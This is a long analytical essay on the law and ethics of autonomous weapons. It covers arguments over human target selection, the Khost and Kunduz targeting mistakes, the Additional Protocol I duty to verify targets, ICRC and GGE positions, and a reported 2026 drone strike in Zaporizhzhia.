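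They draw their evidence from history, including British operations in the Second Boer War, when the army swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag". They also discuss the classification of prisoners in Nazi camps, though they insist that they don't regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by body count, which rewarded units for killing and gave them a reason to define the enemy loosely. In the American drone campaign against terrorist suspects, standards slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery of it had become too easy, and that he'd had to remind people that "this isn't target practice".

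However, people chose the targets in all of these examples, and drone crews often watched the people they were going to kill. The harm seems to have come from bad aims, loose categories and incentives to kill more people, all of which can exist with or without autonomous weapons. A weapon with a narrow target profile might even help, because it doesn't respond to a quota unless somebody sets it to. Renic and Schwarz could answer that autonomous weapons make it easier to act on a loose category. That is plausible, but these examples don't test it.

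The argument therefore supports good conditions for human choice more than human choice itself. It counts at least as strongly against hurried approval of proposed targets as against autonomous weapons. In their later essay, Schwarz and Renic cite an account of work with an American system in which people could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. By the standards of *Crimes of Dispassion*, a person who spends the day like this is part of the problem, even though she has approved every target. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument gives no reason to object to her work, so the two arguments can't easily be combined into a single case for human control.

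Renic and Schwarz worry less about attacks on objects, since objects such as launchers can't be dehumanised. But these attacks might still affect the attackers in similar ways. A unit that measures its success by the number of trucks it destroys has some of the same reasons to be careless about which trucks it hits.

### The argument from better results

Supporters of autonomous weapons object that all five arguments could condemn a weapon even if it saved lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the most detailed case for such weapons. As Sparrow summarises it, Arkin expects that robots could eventually respect the rules of war better than soldiers do. A robot can take more risks to confirm a target, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots first. It would have better sensors and could quickly combine information from many sources. It would not feel fear or anger, or have the biases that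 affect human judgement. Arkin also cites the attitudes and behaviour of American soldiers in Iraq as evidence that the human standard is not very high.

Heller (2023) argues that nearly everyone who objects to autonomous weapons has in mind a soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, is free of negative emotions and does what he means to do. Psychologists have shown for decades that people aren't like this, least of all when in danger. Heller predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have or will.

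In a later, more cautious version of his argument, Heller stresses that the comparison must be made separately for each kind of situation, and that using an autonomous weapon is permissible only where it would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. The state that wants to use the weapon has to show this. He thinks that weapons could meet the test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps not for decades, or ever, in close fighting in cities. A government that accepted this argument would have to keep human choice in many of the places where civilians are most at risk.

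Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Heller argues that the laws of war mostly rely on visible features, such as a uniform, a white flag or the shape of a tank, so that soldiers can apply them. A person, like a machine, tells a pickup from a tank by knowing what each looks like. Sparrow gives harder examples. Children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. People in some places carry rifles by custom. A warship taking on so much water that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat may look much like one that is ready to fight. In 2016 Sparrow also doubted whether machines could recognise objects at all, but machine vision has improved a great deal since then, so that doubt is now less convincing than his doubts about context. He too thought that attacks on ships, tanks, artillery and aircraft in a limited area were the easiest case for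 autonomy, and that autonomous weapons might do better than people there.

So the argument from results is weakest for attacks on people in crowded places and strongest for attacks on military equipment away from civilians, where the arguments from dignity and the right reasons are weakest. Someone could accept both sets of arguments and end up quite close to the ICRC's position.

Sparrow also rejects judging machines against how soldiers actually behave. Suppose that soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants. An officer could not defend deliberately or negligently killing two by pointing out that others kill three. He argues that we can reasonably expect soldiers to comply fully with the rules because they are able to, even though they seldom do. In his view, deploying a machine that we know will break the rules is acceptable only to someone who cares solely about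 the number of civilian deaths. This argument is persuasive about deliberate killing but less so about honest mistakes. No army can expect its soldiers never to misidentify anyone, and choosing the method that leads to fewer such mistakes looks like ordinary care.

Schwarz and Renic's more practical objection is that Heller compares real, flawed soldiers with an imagined machine. They say he should compare them with the weapons that armed forces actually build, which are often trained on limited or unsuitable data and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Heller grants that the data problems are serious, but he replies that soldiers also face situations they weren't trained for, and that no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. He also thinks engineers are more likely to correct a machine's biases than armies are to correct a soldier's. This is a reasonable guess about the future, but it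 isn't evidence that any particular weapon is better now.

### Two human mistakes

In August 2009, an American Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. The platoon leader, Ray Ramos, authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos recalls telling his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

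This is close to the soldier in Heller's argument who, tired and under fire, makes mistakes despite good equipment and elite training. Ramos still argues against autonomous weapons in close combat. He thinks soldiers there have to judge what people intend, such as whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and that software cannot do this however much data it has. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, so he and Heller agree more than their titles suggest. He also says that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day.

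On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew was looking for a different building, about 400 metres away, which Afghan forces believed the Taliban held. When the crew entered that building's coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field. The crew then searched nearby for a building that fitted the description they had been given from the ground, and settled on the hospital. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without it. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there noticed the match.

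In both cases a person chose a specific target and chose wrongly, so human selection does not guarantee a correct target. It is much less clear that an autonomous weapon would have done better. A weapon searching for a building that fitted the same vague description in Kunduz might also have selected the hospital. A simple program that compared the coordinates with the no-strike list could have prevented that attack without selecting a target. Both mistakes are better evidence for giving people software that checks their choices than for taking the choices away.

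Kunduz also complicates the argument from responsibility. The investigation found many people at fault, from the crew to the headquarters, and the military disciplined 16 of them, but none faced criminal charges. People made the selection at every stage, so many could answer for the attack, yet many outside the military thought that nobody had properly answered for it.

### What would show that machines choose better

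A few terrible mistakes cannot show how often people choose the wrong target. To measure that, investigators would need to count every occasion on which people had to choose, including those when they correctly held their fire, and establish what was there each time. Comparing people with an autonomous weapon would require the same information about the weapon in similar conditions, with an enemy trying to deceive it.

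Such records do not seem to exist for people, at least in public. The legal scholar Marta Bo, another of Heller's critics, notes that without statistics on human targeting errors, comparing them with a machine's is difficult. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, since psychologists cannot reproduce combat in an experiment. He relies instead on laboratory studies of human judgement, misidentification figures from Iraq and Afghanistan, and records of how accurately soldiers shoot. The laboratory studies show which mistakes people are prone to, but not how often they make them in a given kind of attack. Shooting records help predict harm to civilians, but missing a target is a different mistake from shooting the wrong one.

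Testing gives better numbers for machines than for people, because engineers can run the same software through thousands of cases. But the numbers apply to the test conditions, and Bo doubts they would hold in new circumstances. A software update could also change them.

Even good error rates would not account for the number of attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, crews pick the wrong target in 3 attacks out of 100 and an autonomous weapon does so in 1 out of 100. If each carries out 100 attacks, the weapon makes two fewer mistakes. But if the weapon is so quick and cheap that the force carries out 500 attacks with it, it makes five mistakes, compared with the three that crews would have made in 100 attacks. A comparison of error rates alone would favour the weapon in both cases. It might also count Orwell's decision not to shoot as an error, because he failed to attack a lawful target.

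Better data would narrow the disagreement but not end it, because the two sides would need the data to show different things. Heller thinks an autonomous weapon needs only to perform as well as soldiers in the situation where an army wants to use it. Shany and Shereshevsky want a strong case that it would outperform soldiers by enough to make up for the loss of human choice, and they suggest that states make this case when they review new weapons. They do not say how large the improvement would have to be. Sparrow doubts that a good statistical record is enough if the question is what an attacker owes to each civilian rather than how many civilians die.

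## The legal duty to verify each target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out what lawyers call the duty of *target verification*. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids attacking it. Sari notes that this duty is also part of customary law, so it binds states that never joined the Protocol.

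An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a hotel can qualify by its use when enemy troops are staying in it, but not once they have left. Attackers may target combatants, and may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. They may not attack a soldier who is surrendering or whose wounds have left him defenceless.

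### Whom the duty binds and how much it demands

When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most states now read the rule more broadly. According to the British manual, responsibility can fall on anyone with some discretion over how the attack happens, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Under this test, an officer who sends a weapon into a valley to hunt for launchers has the duty, because she chooses the valley, the time and the kind of target.

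Under the agreed wording, attackers must do everything practicable to verify a target, and an honest mistake is not a breach if they have done so. An early draft would have required them to *ensure* that they had identified a military objective, but Britain objected that this was unrealistic. What is practicable depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations. A commander may take into account the danger to a patrol she could send for a closer look, or the need for her only drone elsewhere.

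States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. An ICRC commentary holds that even slight doubt obliges attackers to seek more information, a standard many lawyers consider unworkable. Under the British manual, only substantial doubt protects a possible target. Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation.

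Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty, partly because armed forces don't make these decisions that way. Sari agrees, and thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk from a misidentification. A commander could then accept more doubt about a launcher that seems about to fire on a town than about one parked in a field. This standard is hard to apply to a weapon that searches for targets by itself, because somebody has to decide before launch how closely an object must match its target profile. Engineers could give the weapon several settings, but people would still have to foresee the situations that call for each one.

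### The thing actually attacked

Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as the particular person or object that the attacker will strike. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument, Sari points out that it could be an ice-cream van.

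The history of the rule supports him. A 1958 ICRC draft required attackers to make sure both that a target belonged to a category of recognised military importance and that they had "duly identified" it. National manuals also refer to individual targets. Norway's, for instance, says that a planned attack on a person involves locating "the right person".

International courts have taken the same approach. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence asserted that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the kind of zone they took place in. Neither case involved an autonomous weapon, but both make it hard to argue that everything in a "military area" is a lawful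 target.

The duty also continues until the attack. A headquarters may stop being a military objective when the unit using it moves out, so the British manual tells staffs to keep reviewing their target lists. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not satisfy the duty.

### Four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four components, which apply to the earlier example of the officer who sees a truck on drone video and suspects that it carries a rocket launcher.

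She starts by *gathering information* about the truck and its surroundings. The Protocol's drafters expected attackers to use technical means as well as human scouts, so relying on sensors is not new.

She also has to assess the reliability of the information, for example by asking how old the video is and whether the enemy could have built a decoy. The US law of war manual lists a review of accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions. Denmark's manual describes evidence of several independent kinds as preferable.

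The reliability of a weapon that searches for targets by itself depends on where it is used as well as on its software. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 5% of farm trucks for launchers. In a valley with 5 launchers and 95 farm trucks, it would on average flag 4.5 launchers and 4.75 farm trucks. Fewer than half of its matches would be correct, too few to meet even Norway's standard. With 5 launchers and only 5 farm trucks, about 95% of its matches would be correct. The software's confidence score is therefore not the same as the probability that the target is lawful, and whoever sets the threshold needs to know what else is in the area.

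The third component is *legal characterisation*, which means applying the legal definition to the facts. This is usually easy for a rocket launcher but harder for a farm truck that carries ammunition on some days, because somebody must judge how the enemy is using the truck and what destroying it would achieve now.

The last component is *individuation*, which means confirming that the thing about to be struck is the thing judged lawful to attack. The American crew who mistook the Kunduz hospital for their target failed at this. In NATO's targeting cycle, individuation corresponds to positive identification just before an attack.

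### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari applies the four components to two Israeli weapons, relying on their makers' descriptions. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, flies to a chosen area and circles there while it searches for radar signals. It compares any signal it detects with a stored library of hostile air defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts the attack. It can search for about two and a half hours, and its user does not need to know beforehand where any radar is.

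The SPICE-250, from Rafael, is a guided bomb with a camera and *automatic target recognition*, software trained to recognise a type of target. In standard use, a person selects the target, because the pilot assigns a particular one to each bomb. Rafael leaves users to set the policy on whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target. The company has described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for several kinds of target, such as mobile air defences and artillery, and chooses among those it finds. The last two columns below describe this imagined use.

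| Component | Harpy: people before launch | Harpy: weapon after launch | SPICE-type weapon: people before launch | SPICE-type weapon: weapon after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Build the signal library and choose the area | Detects radar signals | Supply data on target types and choose the area | Searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | Decide how close a match must be | Compares each signal with the library | Decide how confident a match must be | Compares each object with learned features |
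| Legal characterisation | Decide that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets | None | Decide which types of object are lawful targets | None, unless it alters its own target profiles |
| Individuation | None, because nobody has picked a particular radar | Settles on one radar and dives | None, because nobody has picked a particular object | Ranks the matches, tracks one and confirms it before impact |

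Both weapons pick out the individual target, but the Harpy's task is simpler. It looks for the signal of a hostile radar, which is very close to the feature that makes the radar a lawful target. But the signal identifies only the type of radar, not who is operating it. If both sides use the same model, people have to prevent mistakes by choosing the search area carefully.

The SPICE-type weapon relies on proxies, features such as shape that tend to indicate a military vehicle but do not prove that it is one. Its accuracy depends on how well those features distinguish launchers from trucks in the place where it is used. It must also track the right object from detection to impact. If it kept learning after launch and changed its own target profiles, it could attack things that nobody had judged to be lawful targets. The ICRC considers that a weapon that learns in ways its user cannot foresee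 would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore illegal under existing law.

### The ICRC's answer: decide everything at activation

In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks but says that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. It says people must also judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

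Because the weapon selects its own targets after activation, the ICRC concludes that people can only make their legal assessments beforehand. It treats each strike on a particular person or object as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The user must therefore be satisfied at that moment that any strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever in the area or whenever it happens while the weapon is active. She must also allow for foreseeable changes, such as a farmer driving home in the evening.

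Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC draws support from a treaty on landmines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. This comparison is less persuasive if, as Sari thinks, mines don't select targets. He cites researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who say the attack might instead begin later, either when the weapon identifies a potential target or when it selects that target for attack.

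The ICRC treats an attack as beginning when the weapon is activated. This has the important advantage of preventing an officer from launching a weapon and claiming that there was no attack to assess until the software found something. It is also a little strange, because if the weapon fires at two vehicles, both attacks began before anyone or anything had found either vehicle. If the weapon finds nothing, it isn't clear that any attack took place.

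The ICRC derives its proposed limits on use from this reading, because a person can assess every possible strike only if there are few of them. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, since these are easier to recognise and their status changes less. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed, by contrast, may look exactly like one carrying fleeing civilians.

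### Sari's three objections

One of Sari's objections is that the technical and legal parts of verification overlap. When a weapon collects data and checks it against a profile to a set level of confidence, it does some of the gathering and assessing that Article 57 requires. The ICRC can reply that the same is true of an ordinary radar. A machine may produce evidence as long as a person has decided that this kind of evidence is good enough, and the ICRC explicitly reserves that decision to people. This reply works well for the Harpy, whose user can understand what a match means, but less well for learned proxies, because the user may not know which features produced the match.

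Sari also argues that there is nothing to verify at activation, because the duty concerns a particular object and no one has found it yet. The ICRC has a better reply to this than he acknowledges. If the officer has good evidence that *every* vehicle in the valley that could match the profile is a launcher, she also has good evidence about whichever one the weapon finds, even if she hasn't seen it. The evidence has to be very strong, and what it shows has to stay true until the strike. That might be possible when hunting submarines in waters with no civilian submarines, but it is much less likely on a road that farmers use.

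The ICRC would forbid launching the weapon if the ice-cream van could turn up and trigger a strike. Sari would allow the launch if the weapon could tell the van from a launcher reliably enough. They disagree about how far to trust machines, but this does not show that the ICRC has overlooked the individual target.

Sari's third objection is that the ICRC contradicts itself. Its paper approvingly quotes an International Law Association study which says that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate" a proposed target. The ICRC paper also says that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued in advance are not enough. Sari argues that if the attack starts at activation, something must collect and judge information afterwards, and in a weapon that selects its own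 targets, only the machine can do this.

The charge about classifying in advance is weaker than the Lieber Institute version makes it look, because that version leaves out the ICRC's exception, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature. These are the only objects the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack. The argument about information is stronger. The ICRC could answer that a supervisor should watch for changes and call off the attack, and it does ask for weapons that allow this. But it also accepts some weapons that nobody can supervise after launch, provided they can destroy or disable themselves. With these weapons, any check on the target after launch is left to the machine.

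Sari thinks the ICRC's position implies that every autonomous weapon is illegal. If people must make every legal determination before activation, and individuation can happen only afterwards, no such weapon could comply. This follows only if individuation is itself a legal determination. For a warship or an air defence radar, the ICRC could plausibly call it a factual question, because little legal judgment remains once the weapon has identified the object correctly. For a borrowed truck, the factual and legal questions are hard to separate, since identifying it as a lawful target means judging how the enemy is using it. That is a good reason for the ICRC to limit these weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's position would be clearer if it said openly that it lets machines do the individuation part of verification.

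### Does the law require discretion in every case?

Some lawyers accept the conclusion that the ICRC wants to avoid. Sari cites Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argued in 2016 that the laws of war oblige attackers to exercise discretion, that automated systems cannot do so, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. On this view, a person who decides case by case can notice when a case differs from those the instructions were written for, a chance to reconsider that an officer gives up by deciding in advance and leaving a machine to apply the decision.

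The main reply is that Article 57 sets out what people must achieve but not which tools they must use. Sari cites several lawyers who read it this way. Marco Sassòli, for example, accepts that all the rules are addressed to human beings, but thinks planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they set the parameters and make sure the weapon has the information it needs to apply them. A similar objection is that classifying people and objects depends too much on context for machines to do it. Diego Mauri considers this objection ultimately technological and thinks better software could overcome it.

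Under the Protocol, a person or a normally civilian object is also presumed to be protected in case of doubt, and some lawyers think that only people can doubt. Sari answers that a weapon gives effect to this presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence is too low. But a confidence threshold doesn't deal with every kind of doubt. An old tank in a playground, one of Sparrow's examples, could match a target profile perfectly, so a stricter threshold would not protect it. The weapon would need a rule about playgrounds, which somebody would have to think of beforehand.

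The argument from discretion is therefore most persuasive where surprises are likely, and less persuasive as a case for a complete ban. Such surprises are unlikely when a ship's guns shoot at incoming missiles, and a gunner who fires at a grid reference has little chance to notice the playground either.

### Proportionality before the target is known

Verification comes before proportionality, because attackers weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage only once they have verified that the target is a military objective. Both the harm and the advantage depend on the particular target. Attacking a launcher in an empty orchard may bring the same military advantage as attacking an identical one beside a market, but would endanger far fewer civilians. The advantage can also change, for instance if the launcher has run out of rockets or the war has moved elsewhere.

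Sari concludes that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has selected its target, and that nobody can complete the proportionality assessment when the weapon is activated. He reaches the same conclusion about the duty to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. He insists that both duties still bind the people who launch the weapon.

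The ICRC agrees that the user cannot assess a particular strike in specific terms, but concludes that she must make sure beforehand that every possible strike would be proportionate, rather than rely on an average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a launcher in the valley has an 80% chance of being in the orchard, where a strike would be expected to kill no civilians, a 15% chance of being by a farmhouse (4 expected deaths) and a 5% chance of being beside the market (30 expected deaths). The average is 2.1 deaths, which an officer might consider acceptable for an important launcher. But if 30 deaths would be excessive, then under the ICRC's approach she may not launch the weapon unless she can keep it away from the market.

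People can usefully assess proportionality before the target is known by making sure that even the worst possible strike would be acceptable. If they are confident that no civilians or civilian objects are within reach of any strike, and that a strike would have no wider effects on civilians, there is no harm to weigh. In a town, the worst case will nearly always be unacceptable. Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari cites, similarly thinks that judging proportionality at the planning stage is adequate only for planned attacks with weapons that do not loiter.

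Where the worst case is not acceptable, Sari sees three options:

- The weapon could send its sensor data back to a person, who would make the assessment. This takes time and needs a working data link.
- The weapon could make the assessment itself. Sari reports near universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make judgements of this kind, which depend on context and on values.
- The weapon could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects. This asks less of the software, but the weapon would often have to abandon good targets, because there is nearly always a house, a car or a power line nearby.

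Breaking off an attack protects only the civilians whom the weapon can detect. A camera in the air could not detect a family in a cellar. The ICRC's preferred limits rely instead on what people know about the area before launch, and they might know about the cellar.

### What the law reserves to people

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has the same legal duties as one who uses a rifle, and she cannot pass them to the software. The draft text in the CCW talks also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", but states could read this as requiring a person either to be responsible for the assessment or to carry out every part of it.

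Article 57 does not explicitly require a person to look at each target, nor does it specify who or what must gather the information or confirm the match. Sari points out that the French version, which is equally authentic, refers to those who prepare or decide upon an attack in terms that are not limited to human beings. That wording is a weak basis for a conclusion about machines, which the drafters in the 1970s probably weren't thinking of. But it does mean that anyone who finds a general requirement of human selection in Article 57 has to infer it from the purpose of the rule or from other rules.

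The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target can still require a person to check it. For example, an officer with a drone over the valley and an hour to spare would struggle to justify not having someone look at a truck before attacking it. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, people must verify a target if they can do so with more confidence than the machine. The ICRC adds that a commander cannot excuse a missing check by saying that her weapon was too fast for one. If she could have used a weapon that let someone intervene, the law may have required her to choose it.

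Sari, the ICRC and Amoroso disagree about cases in which a human check would take too long. Sari thinks the delay can sometimes destroy almost all of the military advantage. In those cases, he would let a machine carry out all four components of verification if it can meet the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC would not let a machine decide what is lawful, however well it performed. Amoroso argues that the law always requires human involvement in verification. Sari's requirement that the machine meet the standard is demanding for most weapons, because someone would need evidence of how the machine performs in the place where the force means to use it.

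## Weapons that strike only a target a person has picked

The strictest version of the principle requires a person to choose the specific target, and the weapon may strike only that target. This removes much of the dispute between Sari and the ICRC, because a person can verify a particular target before launching a weapon at it. The weapon may still steer itself, follow the target and calculate exactly where to hit it. But if the target is a truck that has gone by the time the weapon arrives, the weapon may not attack another truck instead.

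### Where picking ends

The Pentagon's directive, as Sari quotes it, calls such a weapon a *semi-autonomous weapon system* and defines it as one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at one specific radar fits this definition. But because of the word "intended", the definition can also cover a weapon that is able to select targets itself, as long as nobody means to use it that way. It also sets no limit on the size of a target group.

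The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, made a similar distinction in subparagraph A of its description of these weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, the chair added the subparagraph after putting the word "identify" back alongside "select and engage". The extra word had raised concerns that it would narrow the description. For instance, a government might have argued that a weapon doesn't identify its target if an operator has already described the target to it.

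GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), rules out that argument. Under the draft, a system still counts as autonomous if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)", as an officer does by entering "launchers, this valley". The exclusion for systems whose targets people pick themselves came later. Sari records that it covered only specific targets in March 2026 and also a "group of targets" by June.

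Delegations asked what a "specific group of targets" could be, and the chair answered just before the GGE adopted its report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said it is a group that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they identified. A category of targets within which the system decides what to attack does not qualify. The GGE adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its former chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting.

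The chair also said that the description depends on what a system is capable of, and that the GGE had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The American definition differs on this point. A missile might have two settings, one for striking a vehicle that the crew has picked and one for searching an area. An American official could call it semi-autonomous if the crew is meant to use only the first setting. Under the GGE's text, the ability to search seems to make it an autonomous weapon, but the exclusion depends on what people decide in a particular attack, so it isn't clear whether the exclusion applies when the crew uses the first setting.

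The answer matters because the safeguards in the text apply only to weapons that fit the description. Shortly before the adoption, ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken the description or narrow its scope, since all the later provisions build on it. A weapon outside the description must still comply with the laws of war, but the GGE's extra measures would not cover it, so governments have a reason to claim that a person picked the target.

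### Missiles that lock on after launch

Some missiles leave the aircraft before their sensors can detect the target, and find it on the way. In a US paper that Sari quotes, the operator of such a missile "anticipates that weapon will find and 'lock on' to the target" that the operator means to strike. The missile searches a given place for something that fits a description, so it will hit the particular vehicle the operator has in mind if nothing else there fits.

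Sari notes that wider settings can change this. If the missile is allowed to lock on to any target of a given class within a search area, it becomes a searching weapon, even if the hardware is the same.

Delay can have a similar effect. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a crew last saw a launcher at a crossroads, driving at 40 kilometres an hour, and that their missile arrives two minutes later. The launcher could be up to 1.3 kilometres away in any direction, so the missile must search a circle of about 5.6 square kilometres (π(vt)², where v is the launcher's speed and t is the time since anyone saw it). If there is one similar truck for every 10 square kilometres, the circle contains 0.6 of them on average. If the missile takes ten minutes, the circle grows to 140 square kilometres and contains about 14.

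The crew picked the same launcher in both cases, but in the second case the missile has to select from about 15 vehicles, and the crew gave it no information that singles out the launcher. A person's intention to hit a particular target should not count if the weapon has no means of carrying it out. A reasonable test for the strict version is therefore whether the information a person gives the weapon is enough to distinguish the chosen target from everything else the weapon might meet.

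### How large a group can be

The chair's example of a "particular formation" could cover both a platoon of four tanks in a field, which one person can look at, and a brigade, which may have hundreds of vehicles spread over a wide area. If an officer can pick "the 5th Brigade" and leave a weapon to find its vehicles, her choice differs very little from choosing a target class.

A group of targets is specific if people have decided who or what belongs to it before the attack, and the weapon can tell its members from everything else. The number of targets is a poor test on its own. "Every truck in the valley" might mean only three trucks, but it describes a class, because a fourth truck that drives in becomes a target too. A convoy of 30 trucks that a drone crew has followed since it left an ammunition depot can be a specific group, because no other truck becomes a target by looking similar.

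A person must also have judged each member of the group. A military convoy may include an ambulance, and some of a brigade's vehicles may be parked beside a school. Additional Protocol I already forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. A rule that counted choosing a brigade as choosing everything in it would fit badly with that prohibition.

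In practice, this requirement limits how large or scattered the group can be, because a person can't meaningfully choose targets that nobody could have considered. If an officer needs 30 seconds to check a vehicle, she can check four tanks in two minutes. Checking 300 vehicles would take two and a half hours, and many would have moved by then. She could divide the work among several people, but each would still need a recent view of the vehicles.

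Even when a person has properly picked a group of targets, the weapon might have to choose among them. If the crew approves all 30 trucks but sends only three drones, the drones choose which ones to hit. The strict version can allow this, because a person has accepted an attack on every truck. But the approval should also cover the order of attack, because destroying the first three trucks may block the road and make attacks on the rest pointless, or the explosions may bring rescuers to the convoy.

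### What the weapon would have to do

The rule has to apply after launch too, when targets move, sensors fail and an enemy jams the radio. The following general design requirements are one way to implement it.

| Situation | What the strict version would require |
|---|---|
| A person picks a target | The control station stores an image or position, the time, the person's identity and the reason for the choice |
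| The target moves but the weapon keeps it in view | The weapon may follow it |
| The weapon loses the target, or the match is doubtful | No attack until a person picks the target again |
| The target has gone | No attack on anything else, unless a person also picked a backup |
| The link fails before a person has picked a target | No attack |
| The link fails after the weapon has locked on | The weapon may continue only within a short time limit that people set beforehand |
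| The attack is over | Investigators can compare what the person picked with what the weapon hit |

The table treats a moving target differently from a lost one because continuous tracking keeps the weapon on the target the officer picked. If the weapon has tracked a truck without a break, it doesn't matter much that other trucks look the same. But if the truck enters a tunnel and two similar trucks come out, a perfect match with the stored image no longer shows which one the officer picked. A higher confidence threshold wouldn't help, because both trucks might pass it.

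The rule allows a backup target if a person has picked it as carefully as the first. An officer can tell a weapon to hit a certain bunker if the launcher has gone, but not to hit "another launcher", because that describes a class of targets. Rafael has described an upgrade to the SPICE-250 in which the bomb selects a secondary target automatically. This would break the rule unless people had picked the possible secondary targets.

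If a cruise missile loses its link to the crew, it can still fly to the building a person chose. But the crew can no longer call off the attack if a school bus stops outside, and that is a serious loss even though the target is the right one. Sharkey's first level includes a quick way to stop the attack, so he might reject any weapon that continues without a link. That rule would exclude many existing missiles, and an enemy could protect any target by jamming the link. Limiting how long a weapon can continue without a link seems a better compromise, since much less is likely to change in the last ten seconds of a flight than in an hour.

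The GGE's December draft says that the mission parameters of autonomous weapons should not change significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. It also says that states should make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" allows a weapon that nobody can recall. If a weapon is meant to strike only picked targets, deactivating itself would at least stop it from searching for something else, although a drone that falls on a town can still hurt people.

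The draft calls for reviews of later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Such reviews would also be useful for weapons that strike only a target a person has picked, because a software update could turn a weapon that follows one chosen truck into one that looks for trucks.

Under the draft, states must also have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law, but it does not list the data they should keep. A weapon that explodes usually destroys whatever it has stored, and jamming can stop it from sending a copy. Saving the person's choice on the ground before the attack would let investigators see what the person picked, even if they couldn't reconstruct the weapon's last few seconds.

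### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Investigators lacked such a record when they studied the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026, in which Russian operators reportedly chose a gas station and software chose the object to hit. The New York Times published the original investigation on 24 August. Other outlets mostly relayed it, so their reports do not independently confirm it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous" in its headline. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) has a similar headline but says experts believe no human was in the loop.

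According to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the drone dropped sharply towards the station but hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded. A 19-year-old student and two men in their forties died.

Indirect evidence suggests that software chose the object. Rzeczpospolita reports that the journalists saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, with Nvidia minicomputers inside. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. Ukrainian specialists found no antennas for remote control, but a drone without one could be following a programmed route. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted module, from which they read pictures of the terrain and code. Experts concluded that somebody had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

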